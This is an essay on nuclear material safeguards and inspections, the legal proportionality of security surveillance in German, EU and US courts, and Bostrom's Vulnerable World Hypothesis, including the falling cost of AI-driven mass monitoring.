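The leak had lasted at least eight months. Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* reports that 83,000 litres of liquid had run onto the floor, containing 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kilograms of plutonium. (Lyman gives 19 tonnes and 190 kilograms.) Nobody could have stolen this plutonium, because the liquid had collected in a steel chamber too radioactive to enter. But at least 20 significant quantities were in the wrong place. Human Factors 101's *THORP (Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant)* points out that the plant's safety case had assumed staff would discover such a leak within days. A court later fined the operator £500,000, according to Modern Power Systems' *HSE publishes Thorp report*.

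Nuclear Engineering International credits the accounting figures with alerting the company to the leak, "albeit rather slowly", when the safety gauge that should have shown the liquid on the floor had stuck. In 2001 the operator and European inspectors had described near-real-time accountancy at Thorp as fully operational, but after the leak the operator explained that the system had not been designed to track material so promptly. The European inspectors also had access to the plant's data, and Lyman found no sign that they had noticed the leak any sooner.

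Small differences usually have an innocent cause, so staff get used to looking for one, a habit that would have helped a thief at Thorp.

### After Iraq

Even perfect accounts cover only the material that a government has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme alongside the nuclear sites it had opened to the IAEA. The lecture slides *Nonproliferation, Safeguards, and Export Controls* attribute the lapse to the older agreements, which limited inspectors mostly to a few points in declared plants and encouraged a culture of not asking too many questions.

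In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a model for a further agreement that each country can choose to accept. Countries that accept it must declare much more, including their uranium mines, the buildings on their nuclear sites, and factories that make certain equipment, such as centrifuge parts, even if those factories never handle uranium.

Inspectors also get new ways to check for things a government hasn't declared. They can wipe surfaces with clean cotton cloths and send these to a laboratory, which can analyse single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The particles can show that a plant has enriched uranium further than the government admits. Before they start, inspectors take a sample from their own hands and clothes, as evidence that they didn't bring the particles with them.

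The protocol also gives inspectors access to more places. They can visit any part of a nuclear site, and if they are already there for an inspection, they need to give only two hours' notice or less. With a day's notice, they can visit certain other places to resolve a question about the country's declarations, or take samples at a location of their choice. They are not allowed to check everything systematically. A government that can't provide access must try to satisfy them in another way. Some of these places are private property, where national law may require a warrant. Countries can ask for managed access, which lets them hide sensitive details during a visit.

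These powers would have made a programme like Iraq's much riskier to hide, but they don't guarantee that inspectors would find one, because inspectors still need some reason to look in one warehouse rather than another. Lyman reports that the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that detection isn't guaranteed.

### What the inspectors learn

Companies give up the most information. Inspectors learn how a plant is laid out, how much it produces and how much it wastes, which competitors would also like to know. The standard agreement therefore requires the IAEA to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets" (quoted in Nuclear Policy 101, 2025). A country can ask for a separate balance area around a secret process, so that inspectors measure what goes in and out without following every step inside. Nuclear Policy 101 argues that the whole system is too accommodating to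 the industry, which the IAEA also has a duty to promote.

Governments reveal how much material they have, where it is and what they could do with it. For countries with full safeguards, IAEA analysts work out every plausible technical route to a bomb. They don't judge whether the government intends to take any of these routes, whereas an employer who vets workers has to guess at the workers' intentions.

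The inspectors learn very little about individuals. Workers' names may appear on records, and a camera pointed at a storage pool also films anyone who walks past, but the IAEA can encrypt this data so that only authorised staff can read it. The agency does not need to know about a worker's debts, politics or love affairs, and the accounting procedure includes no questions like those asked at Cimarron.

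This restraint was mainly meant to protect governments and companies, though workers also benefited. When diplomats negotiated the standard agreement, around 1970, many countries expected to depend on nuclear energy and feared that inspectors would disrupt their plants or help foreign competitors.

Watching the material also has a practical advantage, because inspectors can report a shortage without establishing who was responsible or why, and the government then has to explain it. Vetting staff would do little to stop a government that wanted a bomb, because it could order trustworthy employees to help. The background checks would also be run by the same government that the inspectors were checking.

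Nuclear accounting is therefore good evidence that security measures can be strong without being intrusive in the sense used here. But it protects against governments, and a plant also has to protect itself against thieves.

### Protection against thieves

If someone takes nuclear material, the most the IAEA can do is raise an alarm. It has no guards at the plants to stop them, and it acknowledges that even its ability to raise an alarm can't give "absolute assurance". Safeguards also don't apply while a country uses material for a permitted military purpose, such as fueling submarines.

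Theft by terrorists or criminals is formally outside the IAEA's safeguards mandate. Lyman explains that each country is responsible for its own plants, including decisions about who may work there. The accounts can still help, since a plant that could detect a small diversion by the government could also detect a small theft by an employee. But an employee's theft can be much smaller than a government's diversion. A theft the size of Smirnov's at Podolsk would not show up in the annual balance of a plant with an error of 80 kilograms.

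Whether accounting can replace vetting workers depends largely on the form of the material. In a store of sealed cans, regular checks of the seals will soon reveal a theft, so managers need to know less about the staff. In a plant that handles powder and liquid, accounting is too imprecise for this, and managers have to rely more on paired work, exit searches and vetting. Radiation detectors at the door are a good compromise, because they check everyone but reveal only whether someone is carrying radioactive material.

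### Iran without inspectors

All of this requires a government that lets inspectors in. Lyman quotes the designers of the safeguards at Rokkasho, who thought "open and full cooperation" between the IAEA, Japan and the plant's operator was the most important reason the safeguards worked. The countries that worry the IAEA most are less likely to cooperate this fully.

Iran is the most serious case at present. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate fully over undeclared material. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. According to the IAEA's November 2026 report, as published by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026), Iran passed a law suspending cooperation in July 2025, agreed on new procedures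 in September and declared them void in November.

A second war began in February 2026, and inspectors have since returned only to the Bushehr power station, most recently in September. That month the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the November report states that the IAEA can't rule out that Iran has diverted declared material.

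Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly stresses that the figure is for 13 June 2025 and that the inability to verify it is not evidence that uranium was diverted. The IAEA also doesn't know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to see it the next day.

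Iran told the IAEA's board, in a statement that Tabnak also published, that its safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, insists that a country cannot suspend the agreement under any circumstances. Iran has an understandable reason not to reveal where its remaining material is while it expects further attacks. But a government secretly building a bomb would give the same reason, and inspectors can't tell from Vienna whether Iran is doing that.

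Even if Iran lets the inspectors back in, they won't be able to resume where they stopped. Grossi told the board in November that the IAEA had lost track of Iran's enriched uranium at the damaged sites about 18 months earlier (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). The inspectors would have to find the material and measure it again. If some were missing, it might be in a secret workshop or under the rubble, and the accounts alone could not show which.

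## When is surveillance for security disproportionate?

A plant that handles plutonium as powder or liquid can't rely on material accounting alone, so it searches its workers, and some of them will object. Courts in Germany and many other countries settle such disputes with the proportionality test. A limit on a right must have a legitimate aim, help achieve it (suitability), be the mildest of the equally effective means (necessity), and do no more harm than good (balance). American judges use different rules, though they look at many of the same facts.

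### A search at the gate

Suppose a state-run plutonium store has 200 workers. At the end of every shift, they all walk through a radiation detector and a metal detector, and a guard checks their bags. This takes three minutes per worker.

Preventing the theft of bomb material is a legitimate aim. The search is also suitable, because one detector can pick up plutonium and the other can pick up the metal a thief might use to shield it. The suitability test is easy to meet. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in its *Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006*, on police data searches, that a measure can be suitable even if it covers a great many people and turns up something useful on very few.

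Whether a daily search of everyone is necessary depends on how well milder searches would work. Guards could instead search one worker in ten, chosen at random each shift. If their searches never missed anything, they would have a 96% chance of catching someone who stole a few grams on each of 30 shifts, since $1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 0.96$, but only a 10% chance of catching someone who walked out once with 2 kilograms. Because the milder search works less well against the worst theft, the daily search of everyone is necessary.

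The search takes a total of ten hours a day of the workers' time, and the guards see what is in their bags. Most judges would probably still allow it, because the workers took the job knowing about the search, nobody is singled out, and a theft could kill thousands of people.

The search would be disproportionate if the facts were different. If the guards noted who was carrying union leaflets and told the managers, the search would serve an aim unrelated to theft. If the operator had sealed all the plutonium into blocks weighing several tonnes, looking into handbags would no longer help. If the guards made everyone undress although the detectors worked just as well, the search would be harsher than necessary. And if the police also searched every home in the nearest town once a month, they might find something the guards had missed, but the burden on people with no connection to the store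 would be far too great.

The necessity requirement does little to restrain a government that wants total security. It rules out a measure only if a milder one would work equally well. Monthly house searches would pass this requirement because they would add a tiny amount of protection that nothing milder could match. Only the final balancing step rules them out. The German judges held that the state's duty to protect people must not override this balancing, because the proportionality test would then exclude only useless or needlessly harsh measures.

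Whether surveillance is proportionate can also change suddenly. If a can of plutonium disappears and six people had access to it, searching their homes is easy to justify.

### The risk that citizens must bear

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) concerned whether the state may allow such a dangerous technology at all. The owner of a farm within a mile of the planned breeder reactor had sued to have the reactor's licence revoked. Germany's Atomic Energy Act required every precaution that science and technology made necessary, but it allowed a licence even if nobody could rule out future damage with absolute certainty. The court upheld the act, holding that the probability of an accident must be as low as possible, and lower still the worse the harm would be. It reasoned that uncertainty beyond the limits of practical reason comes from the limits of human knowledge, and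 that all citizens have to bear it. Spaemann's later demand for zero risk is incompatible with this ruling.

The lower court had also feared that a large breeder industry would endanger individual freedoms. The Federal Constitutional Court declined to take evidence on this, because the answer depended on political developments that nobody could foresee. It reasoned that Kalkar was only a prototype and that ways to counter the danger might emerge. If the danger became probable, parliament would have a duty to act. A few years later, Roßnagel took up the question the judges had left to parliament.

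Leaving the decision to parliament was reasonable for a single prototype. But Flowers's warning about dependence applies here too, because a duty to act later doesn't help much if acting means closing power stations the country depends on. Germany never faced this problem because the reactor didn't start up.

What people count as residual risk can also change. A plane crash on a nuclear plant had been physically possible all along, but the lawyer Wollenteit recalls that on 27 September 2001 Jürgen Trittin, then environment minister, said nobody would ever again be able to call it a residual risk.

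### Five million records

Because some of the September 2001 attackers had lived in Germany, police across the country began looking for "sleepers", terrorists who live inconspicuously until they strike. In North Rhine-Westphalia, a court ordered universities, residents' registration offices and the central register of foreigners to hand over data on men born between October 1960 and October 1983. The police received about 5.2 million records and used computers to pick out 11,004, about one in 475, mainly by looking for Muslim students and former students with origins in certain countries.

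Nationwide, about 32,000 records reached the Federal Criminal Police Office, which compared them with other files, including records on pilots and on people who needed security clearance under the Atomic Energy Act. Records kept to vet nuclear workers could therefore be used in a general search for terrorists, though the operation as a whole did not identify any sleepers.

A Moroccan student in Duisburg complained, and in 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in his favour by six votes to two. The judges accepted that such a search could be suitable and necessary, but not that a general threat was enough to justify it. The people affected had given no reason for suspicion. The police could combine so many files that they came close to a full profile of a person, and the search risked stigmatising Muslims. Under the ruling, the police may search data in this way only if there is a specific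 danger, meaning that concrete facts make harm sufficiently likely in the foreseeable future. Evidence that someone was preparing an attack would meet this test.

Searching for sleepers was especially hard to justify. A sleeper, by definition, does nothing unusual, so the police were treating ordinary behaviour as a reason to look more closely.

Justice Evelyn Haas dissented. She thought the intrusion was minor because the state already held the data, the comparison took seconds, and fewer than a hundred people came under individual scrutiny. Being one of five million entries in a computer is less unpleasant than a police visit, but Haas considered only the harm to each individual. The majority also worried about the effect on society if people act differently because they feel watched.

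Under the Kalkar decision, citizens can't demand that the state remove every risk. In the 2006 ruling, the judges added that the state may not try to, because absolute security is hardly attainable in practice and the attempt would abolish freedom. The state must protect people by means that the constitution allows.

### Keeping everyone's phone records

A 2006 EU directive required telephone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck the directive down because it affected practically everyone in Europe, including people without even a remote link to serious crime. In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), the court held that national governments may not order such blanket retention to fight crime either.

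Several governments argued that they needed the records for national security. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) the court partly accepted this argument. A government facing a serious threat to national security may order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data for a limited period, if the threat is genuine and either present or foreseeable. A court or an independent body must be able to review the order. To fight serious crime, governments may order companies to keep location data, but only for particular groups of people or particular places, such as airports and stations. They could make a good case for including the area around a plutonium store, though the records would also show who had protested there.

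In 2024 the court allowed governments to require companies to keep internet addresses, even for tracing people who share copyrighted films. The companies must store the addresses in a way that prevents anyone from using them to piece together a person's private life.

The national security exception is looser than the German requirement of a specific danger, because a threat can remain foreseeable for decades. The French government has repeatedly renewed a one-year retention order. An order renewed every year affects people's privacy in much the same way as a permanent one, although the government has to justify it again each time.

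### American workers and inspectors

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. The police normally need a warrant, which a judge issues if there is probable cause, meaning good grounds to expect evidence of a crime in a particular place. But the courts have made exceptions that apply to much of what happens at a nuclear plant.

Inspectors may enter some "closely regulated" businesses without a warrant. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a car junkyard, the Supreme Court required a substantial government interest, a real need for inspections without warrants, and rules that tell owners what to expect and limit the inspectors' discretion. The exception is narrow. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the court refused to extend it to hotels and counted only four industries it had recognised as closely regulated: alcohol, guns, mining and car junkyards.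 Nuclear power wasn't among them, but a federal appeals court had relied on the industry's heavy regulation in 1988, when it upheld drug tests at a Nebraska plant.

In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court approved drug tests for railway workers involved in accidents, even without suspicion of a particular worker. It compared the workers with people who have routine access to nuclear plants, because both can cause great loss of life before a supervisor notices anything wrong. The same day, it approved tests for customs officers seeking posts in which they would carry guns or intercept drugs. Justice Antonin Scalia had accepted the railway tests but dissented in the customs case, because the government could not cite a single instance in which an officer's drug use had caused the harm it feared. In *Chandler v. Miller* (1997), the court struck down Georgia's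 drug tests for political candidates because the state had shown no real danger.

American officials therefore don't need to suspect a particular worker, but they must show that the job is dangerous. This standard is fairly generous to employers. It would let the NRC keep its current rate of random testing, which the agency now proposes to halve.

Treaty inspectors raise a different problem, because they verify a country's promises and may have no crime to investigate. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, international inspectors visit chemical plants that could help make weapons. The American law that implements it, passed in 1998, requires officials to ask for the owner's consent, which the owner may refuse for any reason or none. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials need an administrative warrant. To get one, they must tell the judge how the inspectors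 chose the plant, but they don't need evidence of wrongdoing. This follows the reasoning of *Camara*, the case about building inspections that worried Ayres.

If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, in which another country alleges a violation and can name almost any site, the officials need a criminal search warrant with probable cause. This protects an innocent company from a hostile government's accusations. But it makes inspection hardest at undeclared sites, where a violator would probably hide a weapons programme, and where the evidence may be thin or come from a foreign intelligence service that doesn't want to reveal it. The president can also refuse an inspection that would threaten national security. No country asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how an American judge would handle a request for a warrant.

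### Phones near the scene

After a theft from a plutonium store, the police could ask for a geofence warrant, which Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026) defines as one seeking information about phones near a crime scene around the time of the crime. Police in Virginia used such a warrant in 2019 to get location data from Google and find the man who had robbed a credit union.

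On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held that obtaining this data was a search under the Fourth Amendment. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the vote was six to three and the majority thought people keep their expectation of privacy even if they opt into Google's location history. The court had reached a similar conclusion in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) about location records covering days or months. The new case involved only two hours of data, according to ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026).

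The justices did not decide whether the warrant itself was valid. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*, they left lower courts to consider probable cause and whether the warrant was specific enough. It is hard to see how the police can have good grounds to suspect everyone who was near a building. But a judge who rejected all such warrants would protect the thief as well as the passers-by. A request covering a remote gate for ten minutes at night is much easier to defend than one covering a city centre for a day.

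*Chatrie* would probably not stop a search for a stolen bomb. American police may act without a warrant in an emergency, and in *Carpenter* the Supreme Court gave bomb threats as an example.

### Who pays for whose security?

These courts all weigh liberty against security in some way. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron criticised this in *Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance* (2003). He argues that some rights exist to protect people from such calculations, so they shouldn't shrink whenever the danger grows. He also objects that the image of a balance obscures the fact that some people typically lose liberty so that others gain security. In the German data search, the men whose records went to the federal police lost some privacy, while most Germans lost nothing and stood to gain whatever safety resulted. People can choose to give up their own liberty to be safer, but making someone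 else give up theirs needs a justification that this person could accept.

Waldron also argues that a government with more power to watch people is more dangerous to them, so surveillance that protects them from terrorists may put them at greater risk from officials. He adds that before people give up a liberty, they should have evidence that doing so will prevent attacks, since a measure can be popular only because it looks like retaliation or resolve.

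In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend trading liberty for security. They think a reasonably competent government will already have taken the steps that improve security at no cost to liberty. Any further gain in security must then reduce liberty, and when a threat grows, it makes sense to accept less liberty. They want the executive to decide how much less, because it can act quickly and knows more about the threat than judges, who are no more likely to get the answer right. They also doubt that officials generally panic in emergencies or that emergency powers usually become permanent.

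The NRC's later doubts about repeat credit checks are a problem for Posner and Vermeule's assumption about competent governments. They could reply that nobody knew this at the time, and that a judge wouldn't have either. That reply is reasonable for the weeks after an attack, but weak for guarding plutonium, which goes on for decades and leaves plenty of time to find out whether a check works.

Another defence of surveillance is that security is itself a right. *Das Grundrecht auf Sicherheit* ("The basic right to security"), a 1983 book by the German constitutional lawyer Josef Isensee, is the founding text for this view, according to *Datenschutzrechtliche Schranken bei der Terrorismusbekämpfung* (2022). Haas argued in her dissent that more security makes people freer, because they can act as they choose when they are not afraid. The idea resembles that of the 17th-century philosopher Thomas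 Hobbes, who thought people would submit to a powerful state to escape the constant fear of violent death.

Pauer-Studer and colleagues contrast Hobbes with Immanuel Kant, who held that the state may use force only to stop people from hindering the freedom of others, not to control their convictions. Kant's view would allow guards to search a bag for plutonium, since a bomb would end many people's freedom, but would not allow the state to force workers to reveal what they think of nuclear power.

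The possible victims of a theft have rights too, but courts enforce the state's duty to protect people much less strictly than its duty to leave them alone. In Germany, a citizen who claims the state failed to protect them has to show that the authorities did nothing, or that their measures were wholly unsuitable or fell far short. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2020 that the right to "liberty and security" in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights doesn't oblige governments to take specific measures against crime. This difference is sensible because a judge can order the police to stop a particular search, but there are many ways to protect a city, and parliaments and ministers are better placed to choose among them. If both duties were equally strict, judges might also have to require and forbid the same search.

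### When the harm is extreme

One might accept all these limits for ordinary crimes but reject them when a million lives are at stake. If a bomb would kill a million people, a measure that reduced the chance of an attack by one in 10,000 would save 100 lives on average. Many people would accept extensive searches for that benefit. Forgoing the measure to protect privacy would also protect very little of it if a bomb then went off.

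German judges accept part of this reasoning. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Nichtannahmebeschluss* (2010) rejected a complaint from a German woman living in Zurich who feared that experiments at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. But it confirmed that the greater the threat to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act, and that an apocalyptic outcome must be practically ruled out on scientific grounds. In 2006 Haas had applied the same scale to surveillance, arguing that the police should need less evidence of danger when the possible damage is greater.

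But a terrible harm doesn't make every measure against it useful. The expected benefit of a measure is

$$B = \Delta p \times C$$

where $C$ is the harm and $\Delta p$ is how much the measure lowers its probability. If $\Delta p$ is zero, the measure saves nobody, however large $C$ is. Officials seldom know $\Delta p$, and anyone can make $C$ larger by imagining something worse. If a large enough $C$ could justify anything, the most frightening story would win.

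The Federal Constitutional Court therefore ruled in 2006 that the police always need a sufficient probability of harm, supported by facts, although the probability they have to show is lower when the harm would be greater. The judges in the collider case applied a similar minimum. They classed purely hypothetical chains of events as residual risk, and *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) quotes their finding that the woman was "unable to give a coherent account" of how the disaster would happen.

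Surveillance can also lead to extreme harm. A government that can search every home for plutonium can use the same power to find its opponents, and governments with that kind of power have killed millions of people. Anyone who weighs the small chance of a stolen bomb must also weigh the small chance that the searches lead to tyranny. Neither probability is known, so the comparison doesn't clearly favour the searches.

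The collider ruling also suggests that a state should look first at the dangerous activity. If a catastrophe is scientifically credible, the state has to take suitable precautions, and if the state is helping to create the danger, it has to stop doing so. For plutonium, this supports turning the stock into a stable solid more than it supports monitoring the people who live nearby.

Some measures may be forbidden however great the harm they would prevent. In February 2006 the same court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. Reimer (2006), in *Die Schwäche des Rechtsstaats ist seine Stärke*, describes the central question as whether the state may sacrifice innocent people who are doomed anyway to prevent an even greater disaster. The judges said it may not, and this would presumably hold even if the plane were heading for a reactor. But they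 left open what the state may demand of people when an attack aims to destroy the political community itself. Searching a house is also far less serious than killing someone, so the ruling doesn't imply a ban on searches.

The case against unlimited measures is stronger, mainly because the state can already do so much when there is a specific danger. In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the US Supreme Court struck down police roadblocks that checked drivers for drugs, but said that a suitable roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack would almost certainly be lawful. If a can of plutonium goes missing, German and American police both gain powers they did not have before.

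This arrangement depends on some warning. Guards who seal and check cans of plutonium will often discover a theft before the thief has made a bomb. At a plant like Thorp, where staff explained away a growing discrepancy for months, the warning might come too late. There might be no warning at all if people could make an equally destructive weapon at home from ordinary materials.

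## Would weapons that anyone could make require watching everyone?

Plutonium is hard to make, so states can guard the few places that hold it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if an equally destructive technology were easy to make. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (harmful in part). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided drawing a black one so far through luck rather than careful policy.

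### Easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needed only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass, instead of plutonium or enriched uranium.

In Bostrom's thought experiment, anyone can make a nuclear weapon from common materials such as glass. Szilard might have tried to keep the method secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stay silent without telling them why. If the government had closed the physics departments, the expelled students would have tried to guess the reason. If it had banned glass, pieces would still have been lying everywhere. Bostrom's optimistic scenario is that the destruction of the first few cities would lead to police raids on homes, paid informers, continuous digital monitoring and execution on the spot for owning forbidden materials. In his pessimistic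 scenario, societies break up and fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. Countries can't reliably solve the gravest problems between them. And people's motives vary so much that a few, whom he calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

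Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

A weapon could cause a catastrophe even if it were not easy for everyone to make. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make a small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions, one successful group would be enough. Bostrom also describes dangers from governments, such as a weapon that gives an advantage to whoever strikes first, but monitoring individuals does little to prevent these.

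### Why the monitoring moves to people

Bostrom considers four remedies: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing that stops attacks before they happen, and effective global governance. He thinks ending all invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, but that it makes sense to avoid a few especially dangerous lines of research.

Changing people's motives helps surprisingly little. Suppose devastating civilisation could take anywhere from one attacker to a million, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers would then prevent disaster in only about 5% of cases, since $\log_{10} 2 / 6 \approx 0.05$. Bostrom estimates 5% or 10%.

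That leaves policing, backed by global governance where some states refuse to do it. One can set out the case for monitoring everyone like this:

1. Technology may one day let a few people devastate civilisation with ordinary materials.
2. Some people would do it even if they knew that the police would catch them afterwards.
3. Nobody can lock up ordinary materials or keep the method secret for long.
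4. The police can therefore prevent devastation only by noticing the preparations.
5. Anyone might be preparing, so the police have to monitor everyone.
6. Devastation would be worse than universal monitoring.

Bostrom argues for the steps up to universal monitoring. On the final comparison, he says only that even people who distrust government surveillance would presumably want much more of it if nothing else could prevent the destruction of whole regions.

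Easy nukes would be made from ordinary materials like glass and batteries, so there would be no stockpile to guard or check for losses, as there is with plutonium. A country couldn't renounce the technology either, as Spaemann wanted it to renounce fission, because its citizens would still have the materials and know how to make a weapon from them. Monitoring people would become the only defence, rather than a supplement to guarding materials.

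### The high-tech panopticon

In Bostrom's sketch of universal surveillance, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. AI software analyzes the video and sound as they arrive, including the wearer's hand movements. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a "freedom officer", who can ask the wearer for an explanation or send the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. The software blurs intimate body parts, and other people and programs monitor the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of the full range of ways the system could be used.

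He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, the world could run this system for less than 1% of its economic output. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system might save money because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes.

The cost depends heavily on how often the software is wrong. If it flagged each innocent wearer once a year and an officer needed five minutes to check each flag, the world would need about 400,000 full-time officers, which is affordable. If it flagged each wearer once a day, the world would need more than 140 million.

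Bostrom claims that his hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. The reason is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He does not judge the overall balance, says almost nothing about the drawbacks because they are well known, and supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns. In practice he would start with narrower measures, such as stricter checks on people who buy biotechnology supplies. Readers often take the panopticon for his plan. After a commenter objected to this reading in the discussion of a critical essay, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, the essay's author admitted to having been "a little sloppy".

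German and American courts let the police do much more once they have evidence of a specific danger. But Bostrom points out that after a dangerous discovery a government might have only hours or days to act, while a monitoring system takes years to build. It might have to build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off. He accepts that this would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", but thinks the added risk might be worth taking.

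### Cheaper by a factor of almost 300

Software already did part of this work before the recent advances in AI. In *The Super-Scary Theory of the 21st Century*, the economics writer Noah Smith quotes reporting on the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. Some of them buried phones that held Islamic material. The police then made them install apps that searched their new phones day and night for "ideological viruses". Smith acknowledges that the system still depended on a great deal of old-fashioned policing.

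Language models have since made it far cheaper to analyze what people say. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model about as good as the one behind the first version of ChatGPT fell from $20 per million tokens (word fragments) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Someone who speaks 16,000 words a day produces about 7.8 million tokens a year. Running a transcript of that speech through such a model would have cost about $156 a year at the earlier price, more than Bostrom's entire budget per person, and about 55 cents at the later one. Recording, transcribing and storing the speech would cost extra, video would cost much more, and a model of that quality would make many errors.

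There is also evidence of demand. In February 2025 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to write sales material and fix code for a social media monitoring tool. The users claimed that the tool sent Chinese security services reports on protests in the West. In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning other users, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, who wanted help with proposals to monitor social media and track Uighurs' travel. Whoever wrote the sales material evidently expected to find a buyer, though it doesn't prove that the tool works.

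The cost of labour used to limit how many people a government could watch, whatever the law allowed. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff for 16 million people. Watching the whole world at that ratio would take about 45 million staff. A government that can use software instead of staff no longer has to choose whom to watch, so people's protection has to come from laws and from courts that enforce them.

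### The attacker who gets through

Cheap monitoring isn't necessarily good at finding attackers. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction and couldn't be deterred. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. If each tried to destroy one city and monitoring stopped 99% of them, 80 cities would still be destroyed, which would be terrible, though civilisation might survive.

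If a single success could kill everyone, 99% is nowhere near enough. For a 90% chance that all 8,000 fail, the probability $s$ of stopping each one has to satisfy

$$s^{8000} = 0.9, \quad \text{so} \quad s \approx 0.999987.$$

The police would have to catch all but about one attacker in 76,000. Many of the 8,000 would be incompetent, which would make the task easier, but the competent ones would be the hardest to detect. A microbiologist has reasons to be in a laboratory, and a camera around her neck might record much the same hand movements whether she was making a vaccine or a weapon. Bostrom concedes that success would depend on how long the preparations take and whether an observer could tell them apart from permitted work. Developers would also have very few real attacks to train the software on.

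A single country that refused to take part could also defeat the system. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if the country refuses because its constitution protects privacy. Universal monitoring therefore needs an authority that can overrule national constitutions.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković warns that wider surveillance may also create attackers by radicalising people. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity because she was persecuted. If monitoring doubled the number of willing attackers, a system that stopped half of them would leave as many as before. Ćirković would rather map future technologies so that people can see the dangerous ones in advance.

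Some critics doubt that there are 8,000 such people. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Some do, and Bostrom notes that al-Qaeda and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons. But if only one person in a billion wanted to, there would be eight, and the police would need about a 98.7% chance of stopping each one. Ordinary investigation of suspicious groups might come closer to that than filming everybody would.

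The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, questions whether small groups are becoming more destructive. He has yet to see data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or computer hacking. He also fears that reasoning from very unlikely extremes makes for bad policy. The lack of data showing such a trend is a good reason not to build the panopticon now, but it is weaker evidence against a future discovery that would, by assumption, come as a surprise.

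### A tyranny that lasts

The American economist Bryan Caplan wrote about the opposite danger in *The totalitarian threat* (2008). In a passage he quotes on the economics website Econlib (2008), he gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He admits that this involves guesswork.

Past totalitarian regimes tended to soften when the leader died, as Caplan pointed out in a 2005 Econlib post, citing the Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao. A world government with universal monitoring might not. Bostrom himself warns that it could forbid experiments that would show people a better way to live, and that an AI police force might reliably suppress any resistance. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, thinks that AI, surveillance and autonomous weapons may soon make permanent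 totalitarianism feasible, though no totalitarian state has yet come close to dominating the world.

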